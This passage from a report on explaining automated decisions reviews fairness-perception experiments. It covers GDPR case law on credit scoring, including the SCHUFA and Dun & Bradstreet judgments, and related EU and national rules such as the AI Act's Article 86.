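Participants in the biography experiment could override the AI, and they did so more often when they thought it unfair. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it most fair. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary, that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than people who saw task-relevant ones.

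The extra overrides did not improve the decisions. Participants classified 59.5% of biographies correctly without highlighting, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. The differences were not statistically significant. The AI alone classified 8 of the 14 biographies (57%) correctly. People who distrusted the AI rejected its correct and incorrect recommendations in about the same proportion as people who trusted it.

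Highlighting gendered words nevertheless made errors more equal between men and women. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male ones, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, partly because participants wrongly called more men teachers, which doesn't help anyone who is misclassified. Highlighting task-relevant words, the explanation that seemed fairer, widened the gap.

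These participants were using the AI to judge other people and could override it, whereas a refused applicant can only complain. If applicants react the same way, they will complain more often when a notice mentions gender and less often when it lists factors that seem legitimate, whether or not the decision was wrong.

### Empty explanations

Empty explanations, which researchers call placebic, are a useful extreme case because a fair lender and an unfair one can send the same sentence. If the sentence raises ratings, it should raise them for both lenders and leave D unchanged.

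The best-known evidence that empty reasons work comes from a study of whether people agree to a request, not whether they think it is fair. In 1978 the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a photocopier. When the person had twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference, as 24% agreed with or without it, while 42% agreed if the person said they were in a rush.

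The researchers concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content, at least when little is at stake. In 1985 Folkes challenged this by repeating the experiment with different reasons. People agreed less readily when the reason was within the person's control, such as not wanting to wait, so they seemed to be considering what the reason was. Both studies suggest caution about applying the result to a refused loan, where more is at stake, as in the twenty-page request rather than the five-page one.

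The evidence on algorithms is mainly about trust. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted a system about as much with a placebic explanation as with a real one. That doesn't show they would judge it equally fair. In the German experiment, the empty reason made automated refusals seem fairer, but much less than a reason about the individual case did.

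In studies that compare an explanation with no explanation, part of the benefit may come from receiving any reason at all. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by giving the comparison group a placebo. Experiments on notices could likewise isolate the effect of the information by giving the comparison group a reason that contains none.

### Reading too much into a true explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, who read explanations of a model that predicted someone's risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough that the researchers could guarantee every explanation was accurate.

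Each participant saw four forms of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second. For example, a chart of the most important factors shows how much the model relies on insulin overall, but not whether higher insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk.

On the first kind of statement, 85% answered correctly with a chart that showed how the prediction changes as two factors vary, compared with 68% for a ranking of factors by importance, 53% for a counterfactual and 50% for the full model. On the second kind, only 39% recognised that the counterfactual did not show whether the statement was true, though guessing among three answers would give 33%. Results for the other forms were significantly worse.

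The two charts were the easiest forms to understand, but participants also tended to over-interpret them. With the importance ranking and the full model, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that no conclusion could be drawn.

Participants given counterfactuals tended to assume that the factors mentioned were the most important. Compared with the average applicant, the applicant in the loan example lost 20 points for job tenure and only 10 for income. But because the notice says that an income of €55,000 would have been enough, the applicant could easily conclude that income was the main problem.

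The experiment did not measure perceived fairness, but the same habit could affect it. An applicant who reads a list of income, debt and job tenure may infer that the lender's formula works equally well for men and women, which the list doesn't show. Xuan and colleagues suggest that explanations should state their own limits. A lender could add that the list does not show how the formula affects different groups.

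### Who chooses the explanation?

Explanations of an unfair model can also be plausible but misleading. Deck and colleagues cite a formal proof by Le Merrer and Trédan that someone who receives a single explanation of their own result, and has no access to the system, cannot detect that the explanation is untrue.

An organisation can get much the same benefit without saying anything false, because it usually has several true explanations to choose from. John-Mathews, also cited in the survey, uses the term "denunciatory power" for an explanation's capacity to reveal an unfair incident. His 2022 experiment showed that providers have an incentive to choose the explanation with the least denunciatory power, because it attracts the least negative feedback. The lender in the loan example could send only the counterfactual about income, which is accurate and tells applicants what income would have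 been enough, but gives them no reason to ask about job tenure.

This complicates the advice to choose explanations by testing them on users. If the lender tests several true notices and keeps the one with the highest fairness rating, it may select the notice that reveals the least, even if nobody intends to deceive. Measuring D would guard against this, but the lender would have to show participants an unfair version of its own system.

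### Do explanations make systems fairer?

Many researchers claim that explanations do more than raise fairness ratings. Deck and colleagues started from 1,003 records, found 175 articles that link explanations to fairness, and sorted the claims into seven types. The table gives one of the main objections they raise to each type.

| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| Explanations make AI fair, in some unspecified sense | People can understand a system completely and still find it unfair |
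| They show whether a system meets a formal standard of fairness | A system can disadvantage women without using gender as a factor |
| They show where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on assumptions about which differences between groups are unjust |
| They help developers to reduce unfairness | Removing gender or race can increase errors for the disadvantaged group |
| They help people to judge fairness | Explanations can mislead, and there is little guidance on what decision subjects need |
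| They improve perceived fairness | Higher ratings are desirable only if the system is fair |
| They help people to apply their own idea of fairness | People who can override an AI often rely on it too much or too little |

The survey describes three general weaknesses in this literature. Many claims are vague about the kind of fairness involved. Many are made without explaining why the thing being measured matters morally. And some rely on explanations doing things that current methods cannot do.

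The second row matters most for decision subjects, because people often look for gender or race in an explanation and are reassured when they don't find it. Deck and colleagues argue that a low weight on these characteristics is neither necessary nor sufficient for treating groups equally. It is not sufficient because other factors, such as job tenure in the loan example, can carry the same information.

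A system does not have to ignore a protected characteristic to be fair, and sometimes it needs that characteristic to treat people fairly. The survey gives the example of admission tests. Students whose families can pay for coaching and repeat attempts get higher scores, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups. A model that includes group membership can adjust for this.

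Applicants could react badly to such a correction in the loan formula. Suppose the lender adds 20 points to every woman's score to cancel the penalty for shorter job tenure, leaving aside whether the law would permit it. The average woman's score now matches her likelihood of repayment. But a notice that lists the factors must now include gender, and many people immediately object to that. They might rate the corrected formula 2.5 and the original 3.5. D would then be −1.0, so an accurate explanation would have led people to prefer the less fair system.

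A notice that also gave the reason for including gender might do better, as the study of pre-trial assessments suggests.

### Adding group evidence and outside review

One reply to these criticisms is that nobody should expect an explanation to expose unfairness by itself. Deck and colleagues themselves call explanations one of many tools. Explanations may still help people recognise unfairness when combined with evidence about groups or an independent review.

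*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) supports this. Explanations helped participants notice direct bias, where a model used a protected characteristic such as gender, but not indirect bias, where it used a related factor. Participants recognised indirect bias better when the researchers also disclosed information about it. In the loan example, that would mean telling applicants that women score 20 points lower on average because of job tenure.

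People also respond to group evidence when they see it on its own. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the Masters qualification, unequal error rates lowered perceived fairness by 0.41 points, which is a value of D if equal error rates are the standard. Failing lowered it by more than twice as much, so even people with the right evidence may judge mainly by their own result.

Applicants can't collect such evidence because each one sees only a single decision, so either the lender must publish the evidence or an outsider must have access to the system. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose a six-step audit that runs from automated measurements to checks on whether people can interpret the explanations. They argue that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify a system's fairness, partly for technical reasons related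 to faithfulness.

Popoola and Sheppard's audit looks for unfairness that approval rates do not reveal. In their example, a lender approves two loan applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to, but the explanations show that the model counted debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Under their standard, people with the same relevant facts should receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their group. Only someone who can compare many explanations could check whether a model meets this standard.

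Some researchers doubt that auditors need explanations, since they can compare approval and error rates directly. These comparisons can reveal a gap between groups but not its cause. An auditor who sees that the lender approves fewer women still has to work out whether income, debt or job tenure is responsible, and an accurate account of the formula would help. Neither method can answer the questions mentioned in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) about how an organisation frames the problem, where it gets its data and who takes responsibility.

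Group evidence also cannot replace the individual explanation. An auditor might find that a lender treats men and women equally and makes few errors, but would have no reason to doubt a wrong debt figure in one applicant's file. Only the applicant is likely to spot that error, provided the notice includes the figure.

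## What explanation does the GDPR require?

When a lender's computer refuses a loan without any employee's involvement, the GDPR gives the applicant a right to an explanation of how the lender used their data to reach that result. The explanation must be easy to understand and good enough to help the applicant challenge the refusal. It does not have to include the lender's full formula or show that the formula treats people fairly. Little of this is obvious from the text of the regulation, and lawyers disagreed about it until the CJEU settled the main points in two credit-score cases in 2023 and 2025.

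### The relevant articles

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the loan example, the controller is the lender.

| Provision | What the controller must do | When | In which cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | Disclose that it makes automated decisions, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences | When it collects data from the person | At least the decisions covered by Article 22 |
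| Article 14(2)(g) | Give the same information | Usually within a month of obtaining the data | The same, where the data came from someone else |
| Article 15(1)(h) | Give the same information, along with access to the personal data | Usually within a month of a request | The same, if the person asks |
| Article 22 | Make no solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects unless an exception applies, and provide safeguards if one does | Before the decision, and afterwards if the person objects | Exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law |
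| Article 12(1) | Communicate in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, in plain language | Whenever it gives the information above | All of them |
| Recital 71 | Offer "an explanation of the decision reached", though a recital is not binding by itself | After the decision | The decisions covered by Article 22 |

The timing of an explanation affects what it can contain. An Article 13 notice comes with the application form, so it can only describe how the lender treats applicants in general. After a refusal, the applicant can ask about it under Article 15, but these articles do not oblige the lender to put its reasons in the refusal letter. In most of the experiments on perceived fairness, by contrast, participants received the explanation with the decision.

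In its first credit-score case, the CJEU (2023) set out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be fully automated, and it must change the person's legal position or affect them to a similar degree. The loan refusal meets all three, since Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A lender can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off every result without reading it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes guidelines from European regulators that require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". If an employee actually assesses each application, Article 22 does not apply. It is then unclear whether the lender has a duty to explain, because the words "at least in those cases" leave open whether the duty covers decisions outside Article 22.

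The lender may make a fully automated decision, including a refusal, if the decision is necessary for entering into a contract, if the applicant has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

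Rijo traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

The safeguards in Article 22(3) do not include an explanation. The word appears only in Recital 71. Recitals set out the reasons for an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they cannot create a duty by themselves.

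Goodman and Flaxman started the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them, and that this would be a challenge for machine learning, whose models are often hard to interpret.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that the binding articles give people only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general, not a right to an explanation of why it reached a particular result. Legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 concern notices that people receive before any decision. Article 15 repeats their wording, and its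 reference to "envisaged" consequences also suggests a description of what the system will do rather than the reasons for a past decision.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also from 2017, Selbst and Powles argued that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it, who is usually not a programmer, and that it should help that person use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system can be neatly separated from explaining its decisions, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often work out why it produced a given result.

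That last argument is convincing for the loan formula, because an applicant who has the general rule and their own three figures can calculate the 370 points and see why the lender refused. It is less convincing if the lender's general description is vague. A sentence such as "We consider income, debt and time in your current job" describes the system, but an applicant cannot work out any result from it. The disagreement mattered in practice because the narrower reading might have let the lender send only that sentence.

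### When a credit score is a decision

The CJEU had to decide who owes an explanation before it could decide what the explanation must contain. Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency, and the lender and the agency can then each say that the duty falls on the other.

The question reached the CJEU from Wiesbaden, Germany. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not disclose which elements it had considered or how it weighted them, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

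If that argument had succeeded, OQ might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA, which knew how it had produced the score, would not have made a "decision", and the bank that made the decision generally would not know how the score was produced. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it, so the agency owes the explanation. The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person objects.

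The ruling depends on how much weight lenders give the score. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this description when deciding whether a score could count as a decision. A lender that treats the score as one factor among many could argue that its case is different, and several lenders have since left national courts to decide how much weight makes a score a decision.

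### The 2025 judgment

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

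An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken Article 15, but the agency provided nothing more. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answers.

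The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. In paragraph 57 the judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. This right goes beyond the narrow reading of 2017. The judges based it on Article 15(1)(h), interpreted using Recital 71, so it no longer mattered much that the word "explanation" appears only in the recital.

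The right's main purpose is to help people contest decisions. Paragraphs 55 and 56 connect Article 15 to the safeguards in Article 22(3) on the grounds that people cannot properly give their point of view or challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

Paragraph 58 defines the required content of an explanation as "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of a different method would not comply. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the requirement as also covering how the controller used the data. Paragraph 61 also rules out complexity as an excuse for not explaining.

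According to paragraph 59, neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. Sending CK only the formula from the expert's list would therefore not be enough. The judges cite regulators' guidelines under which controllers should find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision.

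Paragraph 62 offers one way to do this. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, proposed counterfactuals with Russell in 2017, partly as something organisations could offer whatever the law required. The judges wrote that a court "could" accept this information, so they did not require counterfactuals or guarantee that one would always be enough.

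Under paragraph 63, a person who wants to check whether the controller's data are correct relies on a separate right, in the opening words of Article 15(1), to access the data themselves. CK could also demand the credit profile the phone operator had received and an explanation of why it differed from the favourable one she had received.

The agency had argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more, and Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU rejected such general exclusions in paragraphs 74 to 76. A controller that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

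This procedure also partly solves the problem of verification. Someone who receives a single explanation usually cannot tell whether it is true, as Le Merrer and Trédan prove. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for CK to check it herself, but the CJEU did not require this. A regulator or court that has the formula and other people's scores could check the explanation, but only if someone complains and the authority has the necessary expertise.

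### The loan refusal under the judgment

The table below applies the judgment to the notices in the loan example. Its entries are predictions, because no court has ruled on these exact texts.

| Notice | Probably enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | No | The applicant does not learn which data the lender used |
| General rule | Yes, with the applicant's own figures | The formula is simple enough to follow |
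| Factors used, with values | No | The applicant learns which data the lender used but not how |
| Feature attribution | Yes, if the lender also gives the pass mark | The applicant learns how each figure affected the score |
| Counterfactual about income | Doubtful | A court could accept it, but it omits debt and job tenure |
| Similar past case | No | The applicant has to guess what the two cases have in common |
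| Statistics on similar people | No | The formula does not use age, so this is not the procedure actually applied |

Given the general rule, paragraph 59 should be read as ruling out only complex formulas that the recipient cannot follow. A lender that uses three factors can explain its whole method in two sentences, but one whose model has millions of variables must find another way to be both accurate and brief.

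A safer letter would combine several forms of explanation. The lender could write that its computer gives points for income and job tenure, subtracts points for debt and approves applicants with 400 points or more. It could then list the three figures on file and the score of 370, and add that the applicant would have succeeded with an income of €55,000, a debt of €2,500 or six years in the job. The lender should also explain how the applicant can correct a wrong figure and ask an employee to reconsider the decision.

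The letter lists the figures on file, so an applicant could also spot a wrong debt figure without requesting the data separately.

The letter would also reveal the formula. The applicant was 30 points short, and €15,000 more income would have closed the gap, so each €1,000 of income adds 2 points. Either €7,500 less debt or three more years in the job would also have closed it, so each €1,000 of debt subtracts 4 points and each year in the job adds 10. Subtracting these contributions from 370 leaves the starting 300. A lender that regards its weights as secret would therefore have to submit them to the regulator or court and argue for a less informative letter. If the formula had hundreds of interacting factors, a few counterfactuals would reveal much less.

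The letter could be accurate and lawful and still leave out the unfair effect that counting job tenure has on women. Recital 71 asks controllers to prevent discriminatory effects, but the 2025 judgment does not require them to tell applicants whether such effects exist.

### National courts and regulators

Austria's data protection authority reacted within two weeks. In a circular of 11 March, it told the trade association for financial services that a general description of credit scoring would probably not be enough and that the information must concern the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

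On 28 May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint from 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the credit agency had denied making any automated decisions. It emerged only during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores for the complainant, which indicated very good creditworthiness. The agency claimed trade secrets but did not identify them or submit them to the court when asked. The court gave it four weeks to explain the procedure it had actually used and to say more precisely why it held the data.

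In a case from September 2025, an energy supplier had turned down a customer after an automated check by the credit agency KSV1870. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that the agency had breached Article 22 and its duties to inform, and gave it four weeks to provide an explanation. According to the campaign group noyb (2025), which brought the complaint, the authority also banned the agency from running such checks on the customer without consent.

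OQ's case returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which produced one of the most specific lists of what a credit agency must explain. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports the ruling of 19 November 2025. OQ had applied to a bank for €5,000 in 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

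The court decided that SCHUFA must tell OQ which data it used, why those data help predict repayment and whether it considered her neighbourhood. SCHUFA must also rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain how changes would have affected it, and say why 85.96% counted as high risk. It can keep its formula and comparison groups secret. Abstract or general information is not enough, according to a summary of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce.

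The ranking depends on how the agency measures influence. In the loan example, income adds 80 points, debt subtracts 40 and job tenure adds 30, so income ranks first and job tenure last. Compared with the average applicant, however, the applicant lost 20 points on job tenure, 10 on income and 8 on debt, so job tenure ranks first. The comparison with the average is probably more useful to someone who wants to know why they did badly, but because both rankings are accurate, a lender that would prefer not to discuss job tenure can justify using the other one.

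The court also asked for the reason each factor predicts repayment, which goes further than the wording of the 2025 judgment. If other courts follow this court, a lender would have to justify counting job tenure at all, though perhaps not why it gives exactly ten points for each year.

OQ asked for her explanation in August 2018 and waited more than seven years for this ruling, which could still be appealed. By then, an explanation could hardly help her contest the original refusal.

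### Who can claim an explanation?

German courts disagree about how easily a person can claim an explanation. The LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held in April that an agency must explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets did not excuse it from doing so. Earlier that month, another Bavarian court, the LG München II (2025), had ruled that no such duty exists without an Article 22 decision and that the company could rely on its trade secret.

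Courts have differed on how a claimant can prove that someone "drew strongly" on the score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a Bamberg ruling that inferred this from the score's commercial use and from letters sent by banks. The OLG München (2025), a higher regional court, expected the claimant to show a decision that rested mainly on the score.

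Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a strict position in its judgment of 11 June 2026. The case concerned a customer whose credit score a mail-order company had requested in 2019. The company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice if a customer's score was too low. A lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score because it was generally a decisive factor for such companies.

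In its appeal against that ruling, the agency mocked the idea that it owed an explanation because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to a decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling. The mere possibility of an automated decision was not enough, and the lower court had not established that the mail-order company made any specific one about this customer, or what effect it had.

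This limit follows from the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which refers to Article 22 decisions, and it spares agencies from explaining every score they have ever sent. But it can make things difficult for claimants. A customer who sees only that the "pay by invoice" option is missing may not know whether a score was responsible, though the retailer does. The complainant in the May 2025 case, whose scores were very good, might also find it hard to identify a decision that harmed them.

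The CJEU may clarify how far the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to retailers that use risk scores to decide which payment options to offer. *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring set for EU top court review* (Westphal, 2025) reported that a dispute over this question between an Austrian consumer group and an online retailer was on its way to the court.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it deactivated drivers' accounts, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. The French regulator, the CNIL, had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and explains the grounds for the fine in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human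 took part in these decisions. The decisions significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through the platform while their accounts were blocked.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the regulator separately found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions it made between 2018 and 2022. The combined fine does not show how much a failure to explain would cost by itself. The nearest comparison is Uber's €10 million fine in 2023, which the CNIL attributes to a failure to inform drivers.

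Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews. If the fine stands, it will be the second largest under the GDPR. The case shows the limits of the duty to explain, because even a perfect explanation would not have made the deactivations lawful if they met none of the exceptions in Article 22.

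### The proposal to change Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the day of the Wiesbaden ruling, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which the Datenschutzbehörde's *Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025) summarises. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

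The proposal would have helped the lender in the loan example. At present, an applicant can argue that full automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract, because an employee could apply the formula or look at the file. Under the proposal, this argument would fail. The lender would probably still have had to explain its refusals, since the duty in Article 15 covers automated decisions that an exception permits.

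The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have moved away from changing Article 22. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was the basis for talks a week later. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22 from the first compromise. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that member states received a revised version on 27 May. In October 2026, Rijo still described the original Article 22, with its three exceptions and its right to contest, as the law in force.

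## What do other laws require to be explained?

The GDPR's right to an explanation mainly covers decisions that a computer makes alone. It may not help a job applicant if a recruiter read the application alongside a software rating, or a borrower if a bank employee considered a score before refusing the loan. Several newer laws cover some of these people, and lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

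| Law | Trigger | Who explains | What they explain | How the person gets it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied | On request | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with similar effects, that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation using the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably later in practice |
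| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | On request | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that an automated system takes or supports | The platform | The reasons for the decision | On request; automatically and in writing for serious decisions | 2 December 2026, through national laws |
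| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit, however the lender reached it | The lender | The specific principal reasons | In the refusal notice or on request, as the lender chooses | 1970s |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | The business | The purpose and logic of the system, and how the business used its output | General notice beforehand; individual information on request | 1 January 2027 |
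| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The controller | "Information about" the decision | Not specified | February 2026 |

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs and credit scoring that denies people a loan. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person affected by such a system can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

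If a recruiter reads every application but sees a software rating next to each one, the employer can argue that a human made the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the employer would still have to tell a rejected applicant that the software had rated them a weak match and that the recruiter used the rating when choosing whom to interview. It would also have to give the main elements of the decision, perhaps that the applicant had no experience in retail. Article 86 does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, or whether it must cover how the software arrived at the rating.

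The AI Act might not apply to the lender in the loan example. One of its recitals excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which probably includes a formula whose three weights an employee chose by hand. The GDPR and the credit directive still apply to the formula because they cover automated processing, whether or not the system counts as AI.

Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already gives people a right to an explanation. That is convincing for loans the directive covers, but the directive excludes mortgages and loans above €100,000. Someone refused a mortgage by an employee who relied on an AI score might still need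 Article 86 to get an explanation.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues in an opinion piece that the new right may have limited practical effect because it exists alongside the GDPR's right and covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not mention this purpose, though the CJEU has read it into the GDPR.

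### When does Article 86 apply?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but only for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* still lists as 2 August 2026. Austria's social affairs ministry had told consumers to expect the right on that date (Sozialministerium, 2025).

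The right may still be unusable for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A company could argue that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

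Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems in service before the postponed rules take effect, the amended AI Act applies to operators, including organisations that use the systems, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. On a literal reading, a bank that has used the same scoring model since 2025 does not owe anyone an Article 86 explanation today, and would not owe one in 2028 unless it had significantly redesigned the model.

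The European Union's recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court might treat Article 86 as a right of individuals that Article 111(2) does not affect, but the operator has to supply the explanation. The right therefore seems to have formally begun in August 2026 but to have little practical effect before December 2027.

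### Consumer credit

The Consumer Credit Directive has a much lower threshold. Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, covers any creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". According to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a law firm's blog, member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national rules and had to apply them from 20 November 2026.

Under the GDPR, a claim can fail because nobody has established how much a company relied on a score. That should not matter under the directive, because the consumer can ask for an explanation whenever a score played any part in the assessment, even if an employee spent an hour on the file.

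The directive also makes the lender responsible for explaining, whereas the SCHUFA ruling can place the duty on the credit agency. Under the directive, the consumer knows whom to ask, but the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score. Górski points out that several companies may develop and use a model together, and that each may know little about the others' part. Lenders will probably need contracts that require agencies to give them more information.

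The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Górski finds this wording vague. "Logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. He suggests using the GDPR as a guide because the language is similar, so a court might well begin with the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. But the GDPR articles on explanation have no equivalent of "risks". The directive gives no examples of these, but a lender might have to warn that the computer does not check whether its data are up to date.

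The right to an explanation is part of a broader right to human intervention. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

The directive also limits what information lenders may use. An assessment must rest on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders also may not use sensitive data or treat social networks as an external source. The applicant in the loan example could therefore argue, after learning that job tenure counted, that the lender should not have used it. The lender would presumably reply that a steady job is an economic circumstance that helps predict repayment.

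Unlike the GDPR and the AI Act, a directive works through national laws. If a member state is late in adopting them, a consumer generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private lender.

### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, whether employed or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and can discuss the facts and reasons behind it with a contact person at the platform.

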